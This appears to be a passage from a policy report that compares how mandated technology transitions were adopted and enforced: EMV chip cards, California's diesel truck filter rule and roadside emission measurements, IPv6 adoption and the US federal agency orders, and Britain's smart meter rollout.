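Before the rule took effect, Alter and Neumann estimated that the United States had 1.2 billion cards and 12 million terminals to upgrade. A terminal cost $200 to $1,000, so replacing them all would have cost between $2.4 billion and $12 billion. Chip cards could cost ten times as much to make as stripe cards. Figliola cites a cost of at least $6 billion for the whole transition, and Digital Transactions reports an estimated $10.5 billion in spending in 2015 alone, most of it by merchants.

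Whether upgrading to a chip terminal paid for itself depended on the type of business. At the loss rates in the Kansas City study, a restaurant that took $500,000 a year in magnetic-stripe payments would lose about $150 to fraud, and a clothing store with the same sales about $1,270. The store could recover the cost of a $1,000 terminal within a year, while the restaurant might reasonably wait until its old terminal broke.

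Alter and Neumann cite a survey in which a third of small businesses did not know about the EMV standard. Of those that did, just over 60% had upgraded or started to, or about 40% of all the businesses surveyed.

A shop that bought a chip terminal remained liable for fraud until a processor certified that the terminal could handle chip payments. Certification normally took three or four weeks, but before the deadline it took four to six months for shops whose software, hardware and payment processing came from different companies. Medium-sized merchants had the most trouble, according to Digital Transactions.

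Visa and Mastercard simplified the testing in 2016. From October of that year, Visa also limited banks to charging back ten counterfeit purchases per account. These changes gave merchants some relief, but the liability date for shops did not change.

Debit cards had a separate problem because a federal regulation requires each one to work on at least two unaffiliated networks, but Visa and Mastercard held the rights to the chip technology. The first agreements to share it with the smaller debit networks came in February 2014, two and a half years after Visa's announcement and only 20 months before the deadline.

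Cash machines had later dates, October 2016 for Mastercard and October 2017 for Visa. Nearly all machines accept both brands, so Mastercard's date was in effect the deadline. Figliola reported concern that some operators might remove machines because the software update was complex.

Fuel pumps took the longest. The networks first gave gasoline retailers until October 2017, because pumps were difficult and expensive to upgrade, then moved the date to October 2020 and again to 2021. Pumps had about six years longer than shops. The delay did harm, since the Kansas City study found that fraud losses at gas stations rose in the first year that shops were under pressure to upgrade.

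### Faster moves abroad and the end of the stripe

The United Kingdom began moving to chip cards in 2002 and had almost finished by 2006. France announced a national rollout of chip cards with PINs in 2003 and completed it by the end of 2006. In the United States, 63% of in-person transactions used chips four years after the liability date.

Hayashi and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the lack of a government initiative or mandate in the United States. The size of the American market and the dispute over debit cards probably mattered too, and the data do not show how much each factor contributed.

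British counterfeit fraud fell by 56% from 2005 to 2013. Remote fraud rose by 79% from 2005 to a peak in 2008, when online merchants began using better fraud detection. This suggests that the shift to remote fraud can be reversed, but that doing so takes measures other than chip cards.

By 2022, over 99% of in-person transactions in western and northern Europe used chips, as did 98% in Canada, Latin America and the Caribbean. The US share was 87%, slightly above the Asia-Pacific region's 84%. Worldwide, the share passed 97% by the end of 2025, although only a little over 70% of cards had a chip, according to EMVCo (2026).

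Mastercard expects magnetic stripes to be gone from all its credit and debit cards by 2033, 18 years after the American liability shift. It stopped requiring stripes on new cards in most markets in 2024 and will stop requiring them in the United States in 2027. From 2029, no new Mastercard credit or debit card will have a stripe, except for prepaid cards in the United States and Canada.

In most of the world, shops and cash machine operators may remove their stripe readers from April 2029. Terminals in the United States must keep the stripe as an option because more people there still swipe.

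## Roadside measurements of California's diesel retrofits

In 2008, California ordered the owners of old diesel trucks to clean up the exhaust or replace the trucks rather than wait for them to wear out. Researchers then sampled the exhaust of passing trucks from a bridge. Their measurements cover both how many owners complied and how well the new equipment worked.

### Fitting a filter to an old truck

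A diesel particulate filter is usually a ceramic block with many narrow channels, each plugged at one end. Exhaust can escape only through the porous walls between the channels, and these walls trap the soot. The soot would eventually block the filter, so the filter has to get hot enough to burn it off. Ash from engine oil does not burn, so a technician has to clean it out periodically.

To retrofit a truck, an installer usually replaces the muffler with a filter and adds a sensor that warns the driver of clogging. The engine has to be in good condition, because one that burns oil will soon foul the filter. A truck that makes short, slow trips may never get the filter hot enough to clean itself.

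A working filter removes at least 90% of the soot and other particles, according to the *2020 Annual Enforcement Report* (2021) from the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state agency that regulates vehicle pollution. A filter does little to reduce nitrogen oxides, which help form smog. California wanted to reduce both particles and nitrogen oxides, so its rule eventually required a newer engine even in trucks that had a filter.

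### A schedule by engine year

CARB adopted the Truck and Bus Regulation in December 2008. It applies to diesel vehicles over 14,000 pounds that operate in California, wherever they are registered. CARB's *Enforcement Data* lists the deadlines for trucks over 26,000 pounds, each of which fell on January 1.

| Engine model year | Filter required from | Replacement required by |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1994 | No filter stage | 2015 |
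| 1994–1995 | No filter stage | 2016 |
| 1996–1999 | 2012 | 2020 |
| 2000–2004 | 2013 | 2021 |
| 2005–2006 | 2014 | 2022 |
| 2007–2009 | Usually had one from the factory | 2023 |

An owner who bought a filter on schedule could keep the truck for eight more years. Many owners may reasonably have preferred to put the money toward a newer truck. Lighter trucks had replacement deadlines from 2015 to 2023 but no filter requirement. Owners of three or fewer trucks could bring them into compliance one at a time, starting in January 2014.

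These dates include extra time that CARB granted in 2010. The recession had reduced trucking, and therefore pollution, so CARB delayed the first deadlines by a year and engine replacements by two or more years for most fleets. Nobody challenged those changes in court.

### The firms that had already paid

In October 2013, CARB's staff reported that about 20,000 of the 260,000 California trucks under the rule still needed a filter. Nearly 15,000 of those belonged to fleets of three or fewer trucks, which had the most trouble borrowing money.

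The next month, CARB announced that it would not penalize owners before July 2014 if they had ordered a filter or a newer truck, or had applied for a grant or loan they were eligible for. It also let owners start using other planned extensions before its board had voted on them. The final amendments, adopted in November 2014, gave small fleets more time for their second and third trucks. Trucks that stayed in areas with cleaner air got one more year for the first step and four more for the last.

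John R. Lawson Rock & Oil, a Fresno company that had already spent money to comply, sued in May 2014 together with the California Trucking Association. They asked the court to void the amendments because CARB had violated two state laws, one on environmental review and one on how agencies make rules. The trial court agreed in 2016. On January 31, 2018, an appeals court upheld the judgment on narrower grounds, in the California Court of Appeal's *John R. Lawson Rock & Oil, Inc. v. State Air Resources Board* (2018). It found that:

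- CARB had in effect approved the changes in November 2013, before it finished its environmental review.
- CARB needed a fuller review, because there was substantial evidence that the delay might significantly affect the environment in the short term. The plaintiffs cited an extra 21 tons of nitrogen oxides and 1.1 tons of particles a day in 2017, compared with the existing rule.
- CARB had not properly assessed competition between California firms. Truckers had complained that rivals who had not paid to comply were undercutting their prices.

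CARB had argued that emissions would keep falling and reach the same level by 2023. It did win one point on appeal, where the court let it compare the amendments with actual pollution at the time instead of the lower pollution that full compliance would have produced.

The ruling voided the 2014 amendments, but CARB could have adopted similar extensions after proper reviews. The ruling also came more than four years after the announcement, by which time many fleets had probably used much of the extra time.

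### Refusing registration

At first, CARB relied mainly on inspections, audits and fines. Estimated compliance among heavy trucks fell from 85% to 70–75% over two years as new deadlines arrived, according to Transport Topics' *CARB Truck and Bus Regulation Compliance Declined in 2015*. In FreightWaves' *California emissions law brings “catch me if you can” era*, CARB manager Bruce Tuter recalled truckers saying, "I'll do something when you catch me."

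In 2017, CARB began searching registration records for trucks that were probably too old to comply. It wrote to the owners and, if they did not respond within 30 days, had the Department of Motor Vehicles block the trucks' registration. Over two years, the campaign placed more than 24,000 registration holds and brought 35,000 trucks into compliance.

Since January 1, 2020, a law passed in 2017 has required the DMV to refuse to register a truck unless it complies with the rule or is exempt. According to CARB's *SB 1 Report*, the same law prevents CARB's future rules from forcing an owner to retrofit or retire a commercial vehicle until 13 years after its engine's model year or until it has covered 800,000 miles, with a maximum of 18 years.

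The table shows the share of trucks that met the requirements in force at the time. The 2017 and 2021 figures come from CARB's *2021 Annual Enforcement Report* (2022) and the others from the previous year's report.

| Date | Trucks registered in California | Trucks registered elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 66% | No figure |
| 2017 | 77% | 73% |
| End of 2019 | 88% | No figure |
| End of 2020 | 98% | 88% |
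| 2021 | 98% | 93% |

Most of the improvement among California trucks came before the automatic check, while CARB was requesting registration holds one truck at a time. But the check's effect was probably larger than the ten-point rise in 2020, because another group of engines reached its replacement deadline on the day the check began. In early 2020, about 80,000 of the 420,000 heavy-duty trucks registered in the state did not comply, according to FreightWaves' *New California environmental law puts thousands of truck registrations on hold*. CARB counted about 12,000 noncompliant trucks at the end of the year.

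Some of those trucks may have left the count without getting cleaner. An owner could sell an old truck in another state or illegally keep driving it without registration. The 98% also refers only to deadlines that had already passed. Tuter estimated in 2019 that about 200,000 California trucks would fall out of compliance in 2023, when the rule would start to apply to engines from 2007 to 2009.

Most of the remaining holdouts were small businesses, according to Joe Rajkovacz of the Western States Trucking Association. The association had sued over the diesel rule and lost, but it supported the registration check because members who had paid for cleaner trucks wanted their competitors to pay too. The Lawson plaintiffs had made a similar complaint. Owners who comply early can come to support enforcement, and a regulator that keeps granting extensions may lose that support.

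California cannot enforce its diesel rule on out-of-state trucks by refusing to register them. In 2019, CARB estimated that the rule covered 400,000 vehicles registered in the state and up to 1 million in out-of-state fleets that reported operating there. For these fleets, the state used border inspections and license plate cameras, and the rule required companies to check that the trucks they hired complied. Two PepsiCo subsidiaries had hired 104 fleets with noncompliant trucks. In a 2020 settlement with the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), each agreed to pay a $24,375 penalty and spend $73,125 on air filters for schools.

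CARB calculates all these compliance rates from records, so they do not show whether a truck's filter works. A truck counts as compliant if its model year is recent enough or if its owner has reported a filter or a valid exemption.

### Measuring exhaust from an overpass

Trucks that carry containers to and from ports had a separate rule with a faster schedule. It banned 1993 and older engines starting in January 2010 and required filters on the rest in stages, ending in January 2013. In January 2014, it banned every engine older than 2007, including those with retrofits. An owner who waited until the last deadline to fit a filter to a 2006 engine could use that engine at the port for only one more year.

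Dallmann, Harley and Kirchstetter measured trucks at the Port of Oakland in 2009, before the rule took effect. Preble, Harley and Kirchstetter (2016), in *Effects of Exhaust After-Treatment and Fleet Modernization*, compared those results with measurements from 2011, 2013 and 2015.

The researchers parked a van full of instruments on an overpass above a main road to the port. A flexible duct drew in air from above the passing trucks. At least once a second, the instruments measured carbon dioxide and several pollutants, including black carbon, a major part of diesel soot. A camera at road level recorded license plates, which the researchers matched to a state registry showing each truck's engine year and exhaust equipment.

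The plume thins as it mixes with the air, so the concentration of soot alone does not show how dirty a truck is. However, the carbon dioxide thins at the same rate and shows how much fuel the engine has burned. Diesel is about 87% carbon by weight, so burning a kilogram produces 0.87 × 44/12 = 3.19 kilograms of carbon dioxide. The calculation is therefore

black carbon per kg of fuel = 3.19 × (extra black carbon ÷ extra carbon dioxide)

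The researchers measured how far black carbon and carbon dioxide rose above their levels just before each truck arrived. If a plume added 0.36 grams of black carbon for every kilogram of carbon dioxide, the truck emitted about 1.15 grams of black carbon per kilogram of fuel, which was the average in 2009. They discarded readings when trucks passed too close together to separate their plumes.

In the table, a high emitter is a truck that released more than 1.1 grams of black carbon per kilogram of fuel, the average for trucks without filters.

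| Year | Trucks with filters | Average black carbon (g per kg of fuel) | High emitters, share of trucks | High emitters, share of black carbon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 2% | 1.15 | 33% | 69% |
| 2011 | 54% | 0.67 | No figure | No figure |
| 2013 | 99% | 0.28 | 6% | 52% |
| 2015 | 99% | 0.31 | 6% | 65% |

The share of the port's trucks with filters rose from almost none to nearly all in about four years. Port trucks use a few known roads and have their own registry, which probably made the rule easier to enforce than the statewide one. Average black carbon fell by 73% from 2009 to 2015, with a margin of error of 22 percentage points. The slight rise after 2013 is well within the margin of error.

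As a side effect of the filters, average emissions of nitrogen dioxide, a harmful gas, doubled between 2009 and 2015, even though total nitrogen oxides fell by 70%. Many filters are designed to produce nitrogen dioxide because it helps burn off soot. The newest trucks had another device that reduces nitrogen oxides, which partly offset the increase.

Port truck owners who replaced a retrofitted truck with one that had a 2007 to 2009 engine probably did not reduce soot, though the newer engines emitted much less nitrogen oxide. In 2013, 28% of port trucks had retrofits, and these trucks emitted an average of 0.34 grams of black carbon per kilogram of fuel. By 2015, none of the trucks had retrofits, and 74% had 2007 to 2009 engines, which averaged 0.39 grams.

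### Filters that stopped working

Of the 73 high emitters in 2015, 93% had engines from 2007 to 2009 with factory-fitted filters. Average black carbon emissions from engines of those years had risen by half since 2013, but the median had barely changed, so a small number of very dirty trucks caused the increase. Without high emitters, the fleet's black carbon emissions would have fallen by 91% since 2009 instead of 73%.

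Preble and colleagues conclude that some filters were failing with age. Design seems to matter, since 12% of Detroit Diesel engines from those years were high emitters, compared with 1% of Volvo engines. The study cannot show how well retrofits would have lasted, because the port rule had removed them all by 2015.

The pattern extended beyond port traffic. *In-Use Performance and Durability of Particle Filters on Heavy-Duty Diesel Trucks*, by Preble, Cados and colleagues, also reports measurements of trucks at the Caldecott Tunnel, on a highway east of Oakland. Across the two sites, as more trucks had filters, average black carbon emissions fell and a smaller share of trucks produced most of the remaining emissions.

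CARB found a similar gap in its own tests. About 93.5% of trucks in a large random sample met its limit on visible smoke, when its records showed 98% compliance among California trucks. In 2021, 7% of the trucks that roadside inspectors checked for tampering failed. CARB has estimated that by 2031, 3% of trucks will produce 65% of the state's truck particle emissions.

A single high roadside reading is a good reason to order a test but weak proof of a violation. The Oakland researchers measured 23 of the high emitters more than once, and only 61% of the repeat readings were also high. Under California's Clean Truck Check program, roadside monitors have flagged suspected high emitters since January 2023, and an owner who receives a notice has 30 days to submit a passing test, Heavy Duty Trucking reported. An owner who does not may lose the truck's registration.

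An instrument on a bridge can detect the soot from a failed diesel filter, but a DNA synthesizer might look and work the same after someone disabled its proof checker. Inspectors would have to test the machine directly, or the manufacturer would have to design the checker so that others could confirm remotely that it still worked.

### Off-road equipment and the rules in 2026

CARB adopted a separate rule for bulldozers, excavators and other off-road diesel equipment in 2008. Its schedule is longer. The stages for small fleets originally ran to 2028, and later amendments phase out the oldest engines through 2036. The DMV's automatic check does not cover this equipment, so CARB relies on inspections and audits of fleet records. In 2021, 89% of the off-road equipment it inspected complied, compared with 96% of the vehicles it inspected under the Truck and Bus rule.

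A separate 2004 rule covers the diesel refrigeration units on trucks and trailers, and only 51% of those inspected in 2019 and 2020 complied. The overall compliance rate was probably higher, because inspectors looked where they expected violations. CARB also attributes the low figure to the large number of units that belong to out-of-state fleets.

The Truck and Bus rule reached its final deadline on January 1, 2023, 14 years after CARB adopted it. With few exceptions, every diesel vehicle over 14,000 pounds that operates in California must now have an engine from 2010 or later.

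California's wider power to regulate vehicles is in dispute. In September 2026, a court temporarily stopped the EPA from requiring congressional approval of the exemption that lets the state set its own standards (Beamer, 2026, *Court stalls EPA plan to override California's vehicle pollution standards*). The exemption concerns new vehicles, while the Truck and Bus rule governs vehicles already in use, so the rule might survive even if California lost the case.

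## Traffic measurements of IPv6 adoption

Engineers decided in the 1990s that all the internet's networks should move to a new kind of address, called IPv6. Nobody can force them all to switch, because they belong to many thousands of separate companies, universities and governments. California, by contrast, could refuse to register a truck that broke its diesel rule. About half of internet users can now use IPv6, but nearly all of them still need the old kind of address too. The US government has three times ordered its own agencies to adopt IPv6.

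### Two kinds of address

A device on the internet needs an address so that other computers can reply to it. IPv4, which dates from 1983, uses 32-bit addresses, so there are about 4.3 billion possible addresses. By 1990 the internet was doubling in size every year, and engineers could see that the addresses would run out. In 1994 the group that sets internet standards settled on a successor, IPv6, whose 128-bit addresses raise the number to about 340 trillion trillion trillion. The group published the first complete specification of IPv6 in December 1998.

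The designers changed little else, but IPv4-only equipment still cannot communicate directly with IPv6-only equipment. *How we measure* (2025), published by APNIC, the registry that distributes addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, explains that the transition therefore needed two stages. Everyone would first run both protocols, known as dual stack, and networks would turn off IPv4 only when dual stack was universal. APNIC's chief scientist, Huston, recalls in *What's going on with IPv6?* (2025) that nobody in the early 1990s could imagine the transition taking more than five years.

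The first stage offers a network owner very little, because a dual-stack network costs more to run than an IPv4 network and still needs IPv4 addresses.

### How address sharing removed the pressure

The central pool of unassigned IPv4 addresses ran out in early 2011. By then, networks had a cheaper remedy than IPv6, network address translation (NAT). When a laptop and a phone in the same home each open a web page, the home router replaces their private addresses with the household's single public address and labels each connection with a different port number. The router then uses the port numbers to send each reply to the right device.

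Mobile carriers also share each address among many customers. Each address has 65,536 port numbers, so a carrier that reserved 1,000 for each customer could serve about 65 customers with one address. Huston (2026), in *IP Addresses Through 2025*, estimates that more than 30 billion devices share about 3 billion IPv4 addresses. Websites can share an address too, because a browser names the site it is requesting when it opens a secure connection, which lets one server host many sites at a single address.

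An outside device cannot start a connection to a phone behind a NAT, and a website that blocks one abusive visitor may also block everyone else who shares that address. But a network can install NAT without waiting for anyone else, while IPv6 is useful only if other networks and websites support it too.

IPv4 prices suggest that address sharing has worked. An IPv4 address cost just under $10 before 2016 and $45 to $60 at the end of 2021, when large cloud companies were stocking up. By early January 2026, the average had fallen to about $22. A network that needs more addresses can buy them, and Huston sees no urgency to do so.

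### What each measurement counts

Google publishes the share of its users who reach its services over IPv6. Ford reports in *18 Years Later, IPv6 Reaches Majority* that this share first passed half on March 28, 2026, at 50.10%. It had reached 49.56% on June 21, 2025. Both days were Saturdays, when people probably rely more on phones and home connections than on office networks, many of which still use only IPv4.

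APNIC runs tests inside online advertisements, which it shows 25 to 30 million times a day. Each ad makes the viewer's browser request one item available only over IPv6, another only over IPv4 and a third over either. Users who can load the first item count as capable of using IPv6, and the third item shows which protocol their browser chooses. Browsers typically give IPv6 a head start of about 50 milliseconds but use IPv4 if it still responds first. APNIC weights each country's result by the country's number of internet users.

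The Cloudflare figure below comes from Shopifreaks' *Google data shows IPv6 carried 50.1% of internet traffic* (2026), and the method comes from Cloudflare's *IPv6 Adoption Trends*.

| Source | What it counts | Share in March or April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Users who reach Google over IPv6 | 50.1% |
| APNIC | Users who can load an IPv6-only item | 42–43% |
| Cloudflare | Requests to its network over IPv6 | About 40% |
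| Seattle Internet Exchange | Traffic between networks | About 10% |

According to APNIC's *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026), Google's and APNIC's figures for individual countries are largely similar, so most of the gap between their world figures probably comes from APNIC's weighting. A reader commented that Google's figure would be 65% to 75% if it included China, which Google does not measure. That seems much too high. Even at China's official share of 77% (宫, 2026, *我国IPv6活跃用户数达8.69亿*), more than half of the world's internet users would have to be Chinese to raise the average to 65%.

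Cloudflare counts requests instead of people, so a heavy user or an automated program can be counted thousands of times. The network engineer Bush (2026) gives the figure for the Seattle internet exchange in *More than half of google traffic is now ipv6*, and objects that Google's number mostly reflects people watching YouTube. However, an internet exchange carries only traffic that passes between networks, and large video and content companies, many of which support IPv6, keep copies of their material inside internet providers' own networks. The Seattle figure therefore probably understates IPv6's share of internet traffic as a whole.

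In China, IPv6 reaches a much larger share of users than of traffic. In December 2025, 77.38% of internet users were active on IPv6, but in June 2026 it carried only 34.55% of traffic. At the end of 2025, IPv6's share of traffic was 70.85% on mobile networks and 32.38% on fixed ones. Someone whose phone uses IPv6 can count as an active user even if their television streams over IPv4.

### The curve since 2012

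Before 2011, almost nobody used IPv6. Many early users had to send IPv6 packets inside IPv4 packets, and one common way of doing this failed 20% to 30% of the time. Then internet providers noticed the shortage of new IPv4 addresses, and 4G mobile networks could run both protocols at no extra cost. APNIC's measure of IPv6 use rose from 0.5% in 2012 to 17.4% at the start of 2018, according to Huston's essay *The IPv6 transition* (APNIC, 2024).

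Growth has been roughly linear since then. Huston extended the 2020–2024 trend and found that it would reach 100% in late 2045. The IPv6 share in Google's data was almost 31% on February 29, 2020, according to Nextgov's *OMB to Agencies*, and it rose about 19 percentage points over the next six years. At that pace it would reach 100% around 2042.

Both dates assume that the remaining networks will convert as readily as the earlier ones did, so neither is a real forecast. They also mark only the end of the first stage, when all these users would have IPv6 but could all still depend on IPv4.

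### Three orders to federal agencies

OMB, which supervised the federal year 2000 repairs, can give orders to federal agencies but not to private networks. Vought's *Completing the Transition to Internet Protocol Version 6 (IPv6)*, the draft of the third order, also summarizes the first two. Federal fiscal years end on September 30.

| Order | What agencies had to do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Enable IPv6 on backbone networks | June 30, 2008 |
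| 2010 | Use IPv6 on public websites, email and other public servers | September 30, 2012 |
| 2010 | Use IPv6 in internal applications that contact public servers | September 30, 2014 |
| 2020 (M-21-07) | Make 20% of networked assets IPv6-only | September 30, 2023 |
| 2020 (M-21-07) | Make 50% IPv6-only | September 30, 2024 |
| 2020 (M-21-07) | Make 80% IPv6-only | September 30, 2025 |

An agency could meet the 2008 deadline by turning on IPv6 in the routers of its backbone, the central part of the network that connects its offices and local networks, and checking that a test message got through. It could leave every website and desktop computer on IPv4 and never carry IPv6 traffic again.

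The 2010 order required agencies to actually use IPv6, but they were slow to comply. In January 2020, more than seven years after the deadline for public servers, the National Institute of Standards and Technology put federal IPv6 adoption at 80% to 85% for domain name servers, 45% to 50% for email and around 25% for the web.

With M-21-07, OMB abandoned its earlier policy of running both protocols (dual stack), which it now considered too complex, and told agencies to start removing IPv4. Removal is a much harder test, because an agency can add IPv6 without breaking anything but cannot remove IPv4 while any essential system still needs it. Proof-checking hardware should also be tested by whether the old option is gone, because a DNA synthesizer that has a checker but still accepts jobs without proofs, as a dual-stack network still accepts IPv4, would not stop anyone.

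By October 2025, no agency had publicly announced reaching 80%, according to *If Not Now, When?*, an HSToday opinion piece by a former technology co-chair of the Federal IPv6 Task Force. An agency that had reached 80% would have had good reason to announce it.

### The audit of the IRS

The most detailed evidence comes from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency. At the end of September 2023, the IRS had more than 200,000 networked assets, so the 20% target required over 40,000 to be IPv6-only. *The IRS Is Not Meeting Key Federal Requirements* (2024), an audit by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, found 28 that were. The IRS had taken 18 of those offline because they had trouble communicating, and the other ten were in development or test environments.

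The agency had instead been working to have 85% of its assets on dual stack by December 2023. Of its 14 public-facing servers and services, 13 ran dual stack and the other ran only IPv4. None of the 25 internal applications that contacted public servers was IPv6-only.

The auditors also found problems with planning and purchasing:

- OMB wanted each agency to test one IPv6-only system by September 2021. The IRS could find no record of a test and ran one in December 2023, during the audit.
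- The IRS told its managers that 186,675 assets needed to move to IPv6. The auditors counted 165,251. Different parts of the agency used different inventories, and nobody had checked the total.
- In 8 of 12 purchases that the auditors examined, staff had not properly documented whether the product would use internet addresses. The auditors chose these purchases by judgment, so the result does not give a rate for the whole agency.
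- All five waivers for noncompliant equipment had expired. The IRS blamed changes in its leadership.

The IRS refused to commit to making its public servers and related applications IPv6-only, because this could cut off taxpayers and business partners who had only IPv4. The auditors replied that running both protocols increased the agency's workload and its exposure to attack. The IRS had the better argument about the public servers, since OMB acknowledges in its draft that public services may need to keep an IPv4 connection for longer, while the systems behind them become IPv6-only.

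That argument does not apply to the rest of the network, because an IPv6-only office computer can reach an IPv4 website through a translator. The IRS said its older systems were not ready and rejected the auditors' recommendation to reach 50% by September 2024. It said it had a schedule to update those systems by September 2026, but the auditors had seen no evidence of that schedule.

### Weak incentives or weak enforcement

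Huston blames slow adoption mainly on incentives. IPv6 is no faster or more secure than IPv4, so a company that pays for it gains no customers and saves little money. For years, internet providers and application developers each saw no point in supporting IPv6 until the other did. Operating system makers added it anyway, but by then NAT had removed most of the urgency.

The account also fits a case where one operator can gain by moving alone. In November 2026, Google began previewing IPv6-only operation for Kubernetes Engine, its service for running software across many machines. According to *Google adds single-stack IPv6 to Kubernetes Engine* (Mitchell, 2026), large AI deployments can run out of private IPv4 addresses before they run out of computing power or electricity. A customer with that problem benefits from IPv6 whether or not anyone else adopts it, and a translator lets the customer's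 software reach outside systems that have only IPv4.

The former task force co-chair puts more emphasis on enforcement. Agencies faced no serious consequences for missing a deadline, so they put other work first. The article proposes new targets that would reach 100% in September 2028, with each agency's technology and security chiefs accountable for meeting them. However, the obstacles it lists also include old systems, tight budgets, a lack of trained staff, incomplete products from suppliers and a reluctance to take risks. Penalties might have made the IRS fix its inventory and run its pilot on time, but they would not have given taxpayers IPv6 connections.

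Comparing countries gives a rough test of both explanations. If a shortage of addresses drives adoption, countries with few IPv4 addresses per person should have the highest IPv6 shares. The address figures and China's IPv6 share are from Huston. Brazil's share is from Telecompaper's *Brazil achieves milestone as 60% of internet users adopt IPv6*, the United States' is from HSToday, and the rest are from Ford.

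| Country | Share of users with IPv6 | IPv4 addresses per person |
|---|---|---|
| France | 73% | 1.26 |
| India | 72% | 0.03 |
| Brazil | 60% (October 2026) | 0.36 |
| China | 54% (end of 2025) | 0.24 |
| United States | About 50% (2025) | 4.67 |
| Italy | 17% | 0.93 |
| Spain | 10% | 0.68 |

India, China and Brazil fit the prediction. So does the United States, which has by far the most addresses per person in the table and made no progress from mid-2019 to late 2024. But France has almost twice as many addresses per person as Spain and seven times its IPv6 share. Africa is another exception, since its registry holds only 3% of the world's allocated IPv4 addresses, yet most of the continent has barely started adopting IPv6. The address counts are imprecise because they often record where a company has its headquarters instead of where people use the addresses.

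China provides the best evidence that government pressure can speed up IPv6 adoption. Its five-year plan for 2021 to 2025 set eight main targets, and the government reported that it had beaten them all. Over that period, IPv6 rose from about 4% to 32% of traffic on fixed networks. These are the government's own figures, but APNIC's independent tests also found rapid growth, from 32% of users at the start of 2024 to 54% two years later. The Chinese state also controls the largest carriers, so it could press them in ways that OMB could not with private American companies.

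The American figure is a poor measure of the federal orders' effect, because the orders applied only to agencies. But OMB hoped that government purchasing would encourage suppliers to support IPv6, and it credits the 2005 order with doing so.

Incentives and enforcement are largely compatible explanations. An order without penalties is unlikely to persuade owners who gain little from a change, and the IRS had no strong reason to remove IPv4 and faced few consequences for keeping it.

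Neither explanation accounts for the gap between France and Spain, which may result from choices by a few large companies. Similarly, more than half of the website hosts in one 2026 measurement support IPv6, largely because a few big hosting and cloud companies turned it on, according to CircleID's *IPv6 Growth Remains Concentrated Among Major Infrastructure Providers*. In India, the mobile company Reliance Jio built its network around IPv6. As a newcomer, it had no large IPv4 network to protect, and its launch prompted the country's other major providers to follow.

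## Audits of smart electricity meter rollouts

Great Britain ordered its energy suppliers to replace tens of millions of gas and electricity meters with smart ones. Unlike the American agencies that were slow to adopt IPv6, the suppliers faced a regulator that could penalize them, but they also needed each customer's consent. The original deadline was the end of 2019, but only 37% of meters were smart by then. Two audits by the National Audit Office, which examines government spending for Parliament, explain much of the delay: *Rolling out smart meters* (2018) and *Update on the rollout of smart meters* (2023).

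### A duty to install and a right to refuse

A traditional meter shows a running total of the energy a home has used, and somebody has to read it. A smart meter records use every half hour and sends the readings to the supplier, the company that bills the customer. Suppliers must offer each household a display that shows what its energy is costing. The government expected households to use less energy and suppliers to spend less on meter readings. In the longer term, it wanted prices that vary by time of day, so that people would use more electricity when wind and solar power are plentiful.

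Suppliers pay for the meters and recover the cost through energy bills. Since 2012, their licenses have required them to take "all reasonable steps" to install smart meters in every home and small business. Ofgem, the energy regulator, never gave that phrase a fixed definition. A household can refuse a smart meter, so Ofgem has to judge whether a supplier with too few installations tried hard enough.

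### Targets from 2011 to 2030

| Set in | Target | Share of meters that were smart at the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Finish by the end of 2019 | 37% |
| 2013 | Finish by the end of 2020 | 42% |
| 2019 | At least 85% by the end of 2024 | Government withdrew the plan in 2020 |
| 2020 | Finish by the end of 2021 | 50% |
| 2023 | At least 74.1% by the end of 2025 | 71% |
| 2026 | All remaining homes by the end of 2030 | 72% so far (June 2026) |

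The 2025 result comes from *Smart Meter Statistics in Great Britain* (2026) and the latest figure from *Smart meters in Great Britain, quarterly update June 2026* (2026), both by DESNZ, the energy department, which leads the program. The 74.1% target comes from a briefing by POST, Parliament's science research service. The target for homes alone was 74.5%, according to the UK government's *Smart metering policy framework post 2025*, after an earlier proposal of 80%.

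The rollout started slowly, with only 2% of meters smart at the end of 2014. The pandemic explains little of the missed 2020 deadline, although it stopped most home visits and large suppliers installed 86% fewer meters in homes in the second quarter of 2020 than a year earlier. The share of smart meters had risen by eight percentage points in 2019, and another year at that pace would have brought it to about 45%.

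In 2018, suppliers told Ofgem that they expected to reach 70% to 75% by the end of 2020. They got there five years late.

### Meters installed and meters working

A smart meter that cannot communicate with the supplier is in "traditional mode", and somebody has to read it manually. The table shows working smart meters and those in traditional mode as shares of all meters. It counts advanced meters, a type that some businesses use, as working smart meters.

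| Date | Smart meters installed | Smart meters working in smart mode |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2018 | 29% | 25% |
| End of 2020 | 42% | 34% |
| March 2023 | 57% | 51% |
| End of 2025 | 71% | 65% |
| June 2026 | 72% | 67% |

The proportion of smart meters in traditional mode has fallen since 2020, but mainly because suppliers have installed more meters. The number in traditional mode was about 3.2 million at the end of 2022 and 3.1 million in June 2026. Suppliers and others told the National Audit Office that the targets rewarded new installations but not repairs. DESNZ disagreed, because suppliers also had a duty to keep meters working.

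According to Ofgem's *Supplier Smart Metering Installation Targets*, suppliers with more than 20,000 household meter points have had to take all reasonable steps since May 2026 to fix a meter within 90 days of learning that it is in traditional mode. These suppliers also set their own yearly milestones for installing and replacing meters, and the milestones become binding in 2027.

### The first-generation meters

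The government wanted every smart meter to work with every supplier. That required a common technical standard and a central communications platform, and the platform did not exist in 2012. The department encouraged suppliers to start anyway with a simpler, first-generation meter that used communications each supplier had arranged. When a customer changed supplier, the new company often could not communicate with the meter. In 2018, about 70% of first-generation meters lost their smart functions after such a switch, and 943,000 smart meters were in traditional mode that June.

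The department had expected suppliers to move to second-generation meters by June 2014. But the specifications became more complex than planned, and the company running the platform took longer than expected to fix its defects. The first second-generation meter went into a home in July 2017. Meanwhile, suppliers had a 2020 deadline, and first-generation meters counted toward it, so they installed 12.5 million of these meters instead of the 5.4 million in the department's plan. The department had set a date when these meters would stop counting, but postponed it four times.

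To fix this, the department planned to connect the first-generation meters to the central platform by the end of 2022. In May 2023, 11 million were connected and about 4 million were not. The platform's operator thought more than 500,000 might never be connected.

The National Audit Office found that the department had sped up the rollout without assessing whether this made economic sense. The largest benefits were due after 2020, so there was no need to hurry. The department replied that customers had gained some benefits early, and that without a firm date suppliers would have kept underinvesting and asking for more time. Both arguments may be right, but the early start left millions of homes with a meter that needed further work. Proof checkers could have the same problem if a law rewarded laboratories for installing them before there was an agreed common standard.

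### Costs, refusals and penalties

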